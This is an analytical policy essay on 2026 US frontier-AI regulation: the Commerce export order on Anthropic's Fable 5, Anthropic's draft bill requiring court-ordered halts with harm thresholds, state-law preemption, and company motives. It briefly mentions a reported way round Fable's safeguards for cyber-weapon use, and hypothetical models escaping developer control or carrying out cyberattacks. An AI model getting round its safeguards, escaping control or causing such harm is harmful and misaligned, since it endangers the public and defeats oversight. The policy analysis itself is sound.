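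Those rules probably do not cover a chatbot. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners. Commerce also had to treat using a model as exporting it. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable gets answers to questions and never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on those answers, which Anthropic has often complained about.

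In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so some of a model's answers might qualify, such as help with a cyberattack. This would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the rules already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to test the theory.

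David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's reasons. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through the State, Defense and Energy review that ordinary export licences get, according to S&P Global (2026).

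Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique it saw demonstrated found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no company could release anything new if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two accounts differ on how serious the weakness was, and the letter doesn't settle this because it did not describe the danger.

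Commerce first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reports. Access returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online.

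Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the government had never before asked an American AI company to do this before a launch. About 20 companies got access at first (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026), and the general release came on 9 July. OpenAI also made significant changes to the model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Eastland and Cook. Nobody ordered OpenAI to do this, but the request came 13 days after the letter to Anthropic, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

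### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that developers answer to a government agency that could act on their test results. The framework would apply to companies that meet its revenue or spending threshold and train models with more than 10^25 operations. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make any of these worse. At least every six months, they would publish a report on the remaining risks. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review.

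Anthropic said that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it was unsure of the best way to do it and offered a menu. In the main version, the agency could act in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
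- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or ban the company from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could limit the agency to these four situations, require it to treat all companies alike, or make it go to court for every remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggested that the law might allow a provisional measure that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

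Khan, in the markup for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), described this as testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the government can block or reverse a release that fails. That description fits the menu's stronger options. But Anthropic also said policymakers could start with something lighter, and lawmakers who chose every safeguard on the list would get a much weaker agency than the FAA.

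### The draft bill, step by step

Politico obtained the draft bill and reported on it on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Business Today, drawing on Politico, sets out how a halt would work:

1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically examines the company and its models. (The company may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.)
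2. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it has to tell the department within 72 hours.
3. Commerce considers the finding. It can't suspend the model, even if it agrees that the danger is imminent.
4. Commerce asks a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia for a suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the department would have to put all its evidence before the judge.
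5. The judge decides.

The 72 hours start when the evaluator finishes the assessment, according to *Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. A worrying result in the first week of a long assessment could therefore take weeks to reach Commerce, unless the evaluator chose to report it early.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework. That is broadly true of the companies' duties, but the bill's provisions on halts are narrower than the framework's.

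| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026, as the press describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that can justify a halt | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | The first three |
| How great the danger must be | Significant | Foreseeable and imminent, and above a fixed amount of harm |
| Halt over a missing or poor evaluation | Possible, for the company's next models | Not possible |
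| Who orders it | The agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | A court |
| Emergency measure before a ruling | An option | None mentioned |

The biggest change is that the draft lets the government stop a model only if the danger is imminent. In June, imminent danger was a reason to let the government move faster than usual.

### Where the threshold falls

The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or severely injured, and result from a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds come from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks companies must plan for, but in the draft they determine when the government may step in, which is a much more serious limit.

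The table applies the reported wording to some invented cases.

| Case | Could a judge halt the model? |
|---|---|
| It is helping a group that plans to release a deadly pathogen this week | Yes |
| It is about to carry out a cyberattack that would kill 40 people and cost $900 million | No, because the harm is below both limits |
| It is helping someone make a nerve agent that could kill 200 people | Probably not, because chemical weapons are not on the list |
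| It is behind 30 unrelated cyberattacks that each cost $50 million | Unclear, because only the total exceeds $1 billion |
| It would guide any novice through making a pathogen, but nobody is known to be trying | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" |

The last case is the most important because it is what safety testers usually find. They can show that a model would help a terrorist, but they rarely know whether a terrorist is using it. If "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, a court could do nothing until the police or an intelligence agency found a plot, and by then the model might have helped other people nobody had noticed. But judges don't always read the word so strictly. In a 1996 case about hazardous waste, the Supreme Court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it is present now, even if its effects come later. On that reading, a model that is on sale and will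 help anyone make a pathogen might qualify. If the law left the meaning of "imminent" to the courts, its main question would stay unsettled until the first emergency.

The reported wording also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths, while a 60 percent chance of 60 deaths means 36. But a judge who asked whether a model was more likely than not to kill more than 50 people would halt only the model with the second risk.

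Fable's weakness almost certainly would not have met the threshold if Anthropic's account is right. Even if Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, Commerce would have had to show a judge how it could cause $1 billion in damage, and how soon.

### What a judge protects against, and what it costs

The June order is a good argument for court control. Commerce acted in secret, gave no details and consulted few other departments. The government reportedly had no plans to do the same to other models with similar cyber abilities. A judge would have asked about all of this. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters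 to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

Anthropic also had particular reasons to suspect that the June export order was political. The Pentagon had banned the company in February and designated it a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California later ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order when it came.

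The California ruling also shows that a court can correct a political order after the government issues it. The argument for requiring a judge's approval first is that a later court victory can't undo the damage from a halt. Anthropic's customers went without its best models for 19 days, and some may have moved to a competitor. But if a dangerous model stays online while Commerce prepares its case, the harm to the public can't be undone either.

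The court itself might not add much delay. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day and, in an emergency, before hearing the other side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator takes the full three days to report, Commerce needs four more to prepare, and the judge rules in two. The model would stay available for nine days after the assessment ended, only two of them because of the court. The gap between assessments could cause a much longer delay. If an evaluator visits twice a year, a danger that appears a week after one visit could go unexamined for almost six months, unless Commerce can also go to court on evidence from a whistleblower or its own testers.

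The burden of proof is probably the bigger drawback. The government bears it, as it does with any power to halt, so the model would stay on the market if experts were evenly divided. The company also knows more about its model than Commerce does. The evaluator's access would narrow that gap, but a judge with no technical training would still have to choose between the company's experts and the government's, and some of the best evidence on weapons would be classified.

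Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the opposite approach, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". This would be quick, but without prompt court review it could repeat what went wrong in June. The provisional measure in Anthropic's framework would be a better compromise. The government could act at once, and if it couldn't persuade a judge within, say, a week, the model would go back into service. A mistaken order would then cost the company a week of sales, which is reasonable when the alternative might be a pandemic.

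### Praise and criticism

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, and "more than other frontier labs have done". All three judgments are defensible. The draft's court-ordered halt goes further than OpenAI's blueprint, which would not let the government stop a release. But on halts, at least, the draft is clearly weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before a court had ruled and has no fixed minimum of deaths or dollars.

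Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* called the proposal lax and saw a conflict of interest in letting companies pay their evaluators. It quoted two experts who wanted stricter rules, Miranda Bogen and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, but both spoke before the draft became public, so neither was judging it. Anthropic answered in a statement to the news agency AFP that the bill gives the government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". The bill does so only for the few dangerous deployments that pass the threshold.

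The draft also lacks support from some business leaders who might have been expected to like its restraint. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Leadership Now Project, a business group, called for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models as part of a wider plan. Their summary of the plan mentions neither a judge nor a minimum amount of damage.

### The draft on Moe's lists

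Moe's lists of what winners and opponents want give a mixed result for the draft.

| Feature | Effect | Place on Moe's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Only a judge can order a halt | Stops political orders, but also slows justified ones | Both |
| Limits of $1 billion or 50 people, and only imminent danger | Rules out most halts | Opponents (weak powers) |
| The law itself names the risks | A new administration can't stretch or shrink the list | Winners (a detailed law) |
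| The Commerce Department decides whether to go to court | A president can stop a case | Opponents (politicians can direct the agency) |
| Outside evaluators look for the danger | The government gets evidence from independent experts | Closest to opponents ("objective" assessments) |
| Duties to test, publish and report | Commerce learns about dangers sooner | Neither |

Court control insulates the decision from politics. Winners would also let outsiders sue if Commerce ignored an evaluator's warning, but press accounts of the draft mention no such right. Court control therefore protects AI companies from a president who wants to punish them, since he would have to convince a judge, but it doesn't protect the public from a president who does nothing about a dangerous model.

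The threshold is better evidence of Anthropic's position than the requirement for a judge. If the company feared only political orders, an independent judge would address most of that fear, and a lower threshold would do it little harm. Asking for both suggests that it also wants to limit halts that a fair-minded government would order. Anthropic could reply that judges often defer to the government on national security, so the law needs fixed numbers as well as a judge. That is a fair argument against vague standards, but it doesn't explain why the danger has to be imminent or why the numbers have to be so high.

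So Anthropic looks like a winner on the duties, which it wants every large developer to share, and like an opponent on the power to halt. The June order can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic published the option of court enforcement two days before the letter arrived and had already worried about a regulator's "political agenda" in California in 2024. The order may still have persuaded the company to choose the most restrictive of its own options. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft. If the new version still requires a judge's order but lowers the threshold, fear of political orders will look like the better explanation.

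## One regulator to the exclusion of others

Anthropic's draft bill combines the requirement for a judge with limits on who else may regulate a model. It would preempt state law and bar other federal agencies from acting.

### Barring other federal agencies

Under the draft, no other part of the federal government could act on its own to stop a company from developing a model, releasing it or using it internally, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Without this clause, the judge would protect Anthropic much less, because an official who expected to lose in court could use export controls instead, as the Commerce Department did in June.

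*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) has a similar clause. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

That clause applies only if the government cites catastrophic risk as its reason for acting, and the bill defines that risk with the same casualty and damage figures as Anthropic's draft. An administration could avoid the clause by claiming that the danger was serious but smaller, and still use export controls. Anthropic's draft, as the press describes it, bars other halts regardless of the reason. Depending on its wording, it might also stop agencies from acting on unrelated complaints, for example if the FTC found that a company had sold a model fraudulently.

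### Why the remaining regulator has to be strong

Suppose that three states and one federal agency each have a 30 percent chance of catching a dangerous lapse at an AI company, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one catches it is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). If Congress leaves only the federal agency, the chance falls to 30 percent unless the agency gets better. But suppose each regulator also has a 5 percent chance of punishing a company that did nothing wrong. The company then faces about a 19 percent chance of a wrongful penalty with four regulators, compared with 5 percent with one.

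Exclusivity can spare a careful company some trouble without harming the public, but only if the remaining regulator is about as good as all the regulators combined. These invented numbers overstate the loss from relying on one regulator, because regulators who read the same company reports tend to miss the same things.

American banking shows the risk of letting one regulator displace others. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, declared that many state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks. Critics said the office brought few cases of its own. After the financial crisis, Congress narrowed the office's power to override state consumer laws.

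In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) applies a similar test to AI. He would accept "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He opposes displacing state laws on subjects where the federal law offers nothing in return.

### What the companies asked for

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if the developer had signed either a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI. The request came in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. It was not a request for preemption, since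 a governor can't preempt his own state's law. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI.

The European code supports a binding law that a regulator can enforce, whereas the CAISI agreement was voluntary. Lehane did not propose requiring companies to do well in the tests or keep the agreement in force. Under his proposal, a company could have satisfied California by signing an agreement that gave nobody the power to penalise it. SB 53 as enacted has a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least roughly as strict as California's.

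By June 2026 OpenAI was offering Congress more, in a blueprint that the markup from the Institute for Security and Technology describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override those state laws. In August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 with monitoring of models during training and tougher cybersecurity rules, according to a blog post by Alex Goryachev (2026). That suggests OpenAI no longer treats state law only as a nuisance, although a stricter California law would place little burden on the company if Congress soon overrode it.

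Anthropic at first opposed preemption. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against a 2025 Republican plan to block most state AI laws for ten years. Amodei wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop" (quoted in Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

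In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", a line that The Straits Times quoted when the draft bill came out in October. The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. The case that it does is good on audits, which California and New York don't require. The case is weaker on dangerous models, because the only federal power to halt one would be narrow and no other agency could make up for it.

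Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support preempting state laws that affect frontier models, as part of a national framework focused on security. Meta has campaigned against state AI rules but has been less specific about which ones Congress should displace. Both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national standard.

| Proposal | State rules that would give way | What would replace them |
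|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | Laws that affect frontier models | A national framework focused on security |
| OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | None, but a company could comply by signing another agreement | The European code or a federal safety agreement |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Laws on the same risks | Similar federal duties and compulsory CAISI tests |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | None without a strong federal law | Testing, publication and outside evaluation |
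| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Federal transparency rules and licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects, and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects, and court-ordered halts |

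### How far the House bills would reach

The Great American AI Act draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It defines "development" to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and rules on what happens after a company deploys a model.

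Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does, not only what it claims to regulate. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because in practice the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state rule about how chatbots talk to children might be struck down if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) raises the same difficulty, since many state laws mix duties on development with duties on use.

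The draft would also displace laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock says it would also displace parts of a Texas law that prohibits developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He is more worried about the laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the models will be more powerful, so he judged the draft harmful on balance, although he thought it contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

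The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, would displace much less state law. It covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, and it expressly preserves state rules that protect minors. But it drops the three-year limit, so the displacement would last until Congress changed the law. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force. The sponsors evidently intend to displace those laws too, because the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

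### The state laws at stake

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 passed in 2026. Like SB 53, both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but each state assigns oversight to a different kind of body.

| Law | Oversight | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services takes reports, and the Attorney General sues | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
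| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules | 72 hours | Not required | $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | No explicit power for any agency to write rules | 72 hours | Every year | $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and the Commerce Department, with power to write rules | 15 days | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | $1 million per violation per day |

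New York's department mostly supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how to examine a company but has little experience with AI models. Its new office would still be the only state body with a standing duty to oversee frontier developers and the power to write more detailed rules for them. Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator could police software companies in California as thoroughly as the Commerce Department.

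He also doubts that Illinois's audits will work for long. Developers choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, and no Illinois agency has explicit power to tighten the law's vague requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". A federal licensing system could do better, so replacing the Illinois audits with those in the FRONTIER Act would probably help the public.

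States would keep some enforcement power under the FRONTIER Act, since their attorneys general could opt in to sue over violations of the federal duties. But a state could not sue a company while the US Attorney General was suing it over the same violation, and a federal suit would suspend a state case already under way. A lenient administration could therefore sue first and settle cheaply, though the state's case could resume if the federal one ended without a binding resolution. New York's own office would no longer decide what the companies had to do.

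### Overriding the states without Congress

After the moratorium failed, Trump tried to achieve something similar with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

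Butler is right that an order can't repeal a state law, but the administration has influenced states anyway. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Such pressure gives companies some of the benefit of preemption without any federal duties in exchange.

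### The companies' case for one set of rules

The companies say that state rules duplicate one another, sometimes conflict and give states work they can't do well. Lehane argued that safety reviews can require sensitive information and national security knowledge that only a federal body has. This is a strong argument about testing whether models can help with biological weapons, but it matters less for the state laws in question, which mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents.

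The evidence on cost is weak. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but few of them concerned frontier developers. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, also says that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. The frontier laws put their main duties on companies with large revenues, so repealing them would give small firms little relief.

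### The reply from states and unions

Opponents answer that Congress may never act, and that if it does, its rules may soon be out of date. In MeriTalk's report on the Great American AI Act draft, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said her members opposed preempting state authority over both the development and the use of AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use a three-year freeze to challenge other state measures in court. By December 2026 California had enforceable rules for frontier developers, while Congress still hadn't agreed on a bill.

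Many state officials accept that the federal government should lead on the most serious AI risks. In November the National Governors Association called for the federal government to oversee national and international risks and for states to govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility roughly this way. The unions want more, because AI is more likely to affect their members through hiring, scheduling and layoffs than through a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

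### How many of the duties conflict

No two duties in the table of state laws strictly conflict, because a company can obey both. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, and sooner where a shorter emergency deadline applies, also meets the 15-day deadline. A company that hires an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule in California. Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the three laws substantially identical. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the more ambitious state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law.

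The companies have to send similar documents to several offices and check slightly different definitions of an incident. This takes staff time, but a developer that spends billions on models can afford the staff. The differences could grow, since New York can write new rules and other states may pass their own laws after Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

Schruers gave a better example of conflict in a debate on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is the clearest conflict, but the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would leave those rules in place because it specifically preserves state laws on age verification. The laws that the bill would displace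 hardly conflict.

On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Butler made a similar argument in the debate. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rule that federal law prevails. Schruers's members would gain much less from this, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

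A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. A higher fine for the same offence is easy to judge, but a 72-hour deadline is harder, since Anthropic argued in 2024 that short deadlines distract the people dealing with an incident. A state law that made companies publish more of their test results could inform the public and also help an attacker. Unless Congress gives this decision to an agency, the companies and the states will litigate it one provision at a time.

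## Company motives and company influence

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but Congress never created one. In other cases, legislators adopt what a company asked for because they already wanted it. So a company's motive for favouring a design and its effect on the law need separate evidence.

### Four explanations of the companies' positions

The usual explanations for companies' positions on regulation are profit, fear of a hostile government, sincere concern about danger, and reputation. Each implies different changes in those positions since 2023 and different disagreements among companies.

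| Explanation | Expected change, 2023 to 2026 | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and entry barriers | Support for licences falls once a licence can't stop the strongest rivals | Follows business models, so companies that publish weights resist duties on developers |
| Fear of a hostile government | Demands for courts and narrow powers grow after a clash with officials | Companies in conflict with the White House want more protection than its friends do |
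| Sincere concern about danger | Requests get stricter as models get more capable, whoever is president | Follows what each company's leaders believe about the danger |
| Reputation | Support rises and falls with public worry, and is weaker in private | Companies that advertise their safety ask for more |

Profit explains the companies' disagreements fairly well. Meta, which gives models away, fought California's duties on developers, and IBM, which mostly sells AI for particular uses, wanted rules on how AI is used. One version of this explanation, which comes from Stigler, is that companies seek regulation that keeps competitors out. The law professor Gregory Dickinson defends it in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), arguing that laws written for one technology tend to entrench its largest firms, because those firms are organised and the public that pays is not. He would leave AI mostly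 to general law on fraud, contracts and injury.

The largest firms spent 2024 and 2025 resisting new rules, which is odd if they want regulation to serve as a barrier to entry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One expert thought AI developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because they hadn't turned their models into successful businesses. Another thought regulatory barriers mattered little when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date, but the second still applies.

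A simpler profit motive, to keep costs down and avoid fifty sets of state rules, fits OpenAI better. Its main federal proposals since 2025 have included relief from state law. Ball adds that large technology firms have often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. OpenAI's wish for a single point of contact at the Commerce Department looks like an example. A profit motive does not explain Anthropic's 2024 offer to accept liability for other people's misuse of its models as well.

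**Fear of a hostile government** closely fits how Anthropic's position changed. The company fell out with the Pentagon over questions such as whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in that dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Anthropic's June framework then listed court approval as an option, and the draft bill that followed the export order made it a requirement.

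OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act even though officials had made it limit GPT-5.6. That experience should have given it the same fear of a politically motivated regulator that Anthropic has. The act allows halts before any judge has ruled, although its limits on other officials would give OpenAI some protection. Anthropic's fear also predates its quarrel with Trump, since it worried about a regulator's political agenda in California, which Democrats run.

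A company might fear groups whose incomes AI threatens, as well as politicians. Ball notes that these groups include teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and that any of them could try to turn a central regulator against AI. A company with that worry would want the regulator's mandate limited to catastrophes, which is what most of the companies ask for. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophes would ask for the same mandate, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive.

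The clearest evidence against **sincere concern** as the motive is that Altman wanted less regulation in 2025 than in 2023, although the models had become far more capable. Requests did get stricter in 2026, when OpenAI accepted compulsory testing and Hassabis proposed a body that could keep a model off the market. But by then states had passed laws and Congress had bills, so even an unconcerned company would have had reason to offer concessions.

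Concern about AI's dangers better explains why companies differ. Amodei, who puts the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, has generally accepted more duties than Altman, and Musk supported SB 1047 although xAI would have had to obey it. Someone worried about AI can also oppose a particular regulator, for instance because it might write the wrong tests into law, so Anthropic's campaign against the Frontier Model Division doesn't count against its sincerity. The October draft does count against it, because it is difficult to see why someone with Amodei's estimate of the danger would want a judge to be powerless over an attack expected to kill 40 people.

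**Reputation** fits the timing of OpenAI's changes better than the other three motives do. The company asked for licensing when ChatGPT had just alarmed the public, for light regulation when a deregulating president took office, and for compulsory tests when the public was worried again. In NBC's 2026 midterm exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

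Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is consistent with that. The draft it circulated privately was narrower on halts than the framework it had published, and it did not promise to revise the draft until the press had the text. However, a company's reputation with the White House can differ from its reputation with the public, and Anthropic accepted a bad one with the White House for most of 2025 and 2026.

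The best explanation probably differs by company. Commercial interest and the political mood account for most of what OpenAI has asked for, Meta's business model accounts for most of its resistance, and Anthropic seems genuinely worried about both the technology and government officials. Each company needs enormous sums from investors or its own sales to stay at the frontier, so even a sincere founder can only ask for rules that the business would survive.

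### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues studied how companies try to shape American AI policy. They define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, which excludes both bad laws that nobody lobbied for and lobbying that fails. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocates and funders, and four with European think tanks. Nobody they contacted worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models.

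The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the most frequent answers. It also includes donations, which matter more now than they did at the time of the interviews.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
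| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts from officials or choosing which ones they see | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and friendships with journalists | 7 |
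| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Agenda-setting came first partly because companies had already written policies for themselves. Experts worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would become the template for legislation. SB 53, which requires companies to publish similar frameworks, suggests they were right. The former congressional staffer described a subtler form of agenda-setting, in which companies like to argue over technical details. The staffer compared a legislator who joins in to someone disputing the military's statistics with the military.

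In another example, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to work on policy at Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Nobody has shown that the hire led to the extra seat.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas people who worry about entry barriers expect it to lead to strict ones. None of the experts thought that companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulators, which counts against reading the companies' designs as self-protection. Timing may explain this, though, because the interviews ended in the month when Wiener introduced SB 1047, and hardly any proposals for an American AI regulator had been drafted before then.

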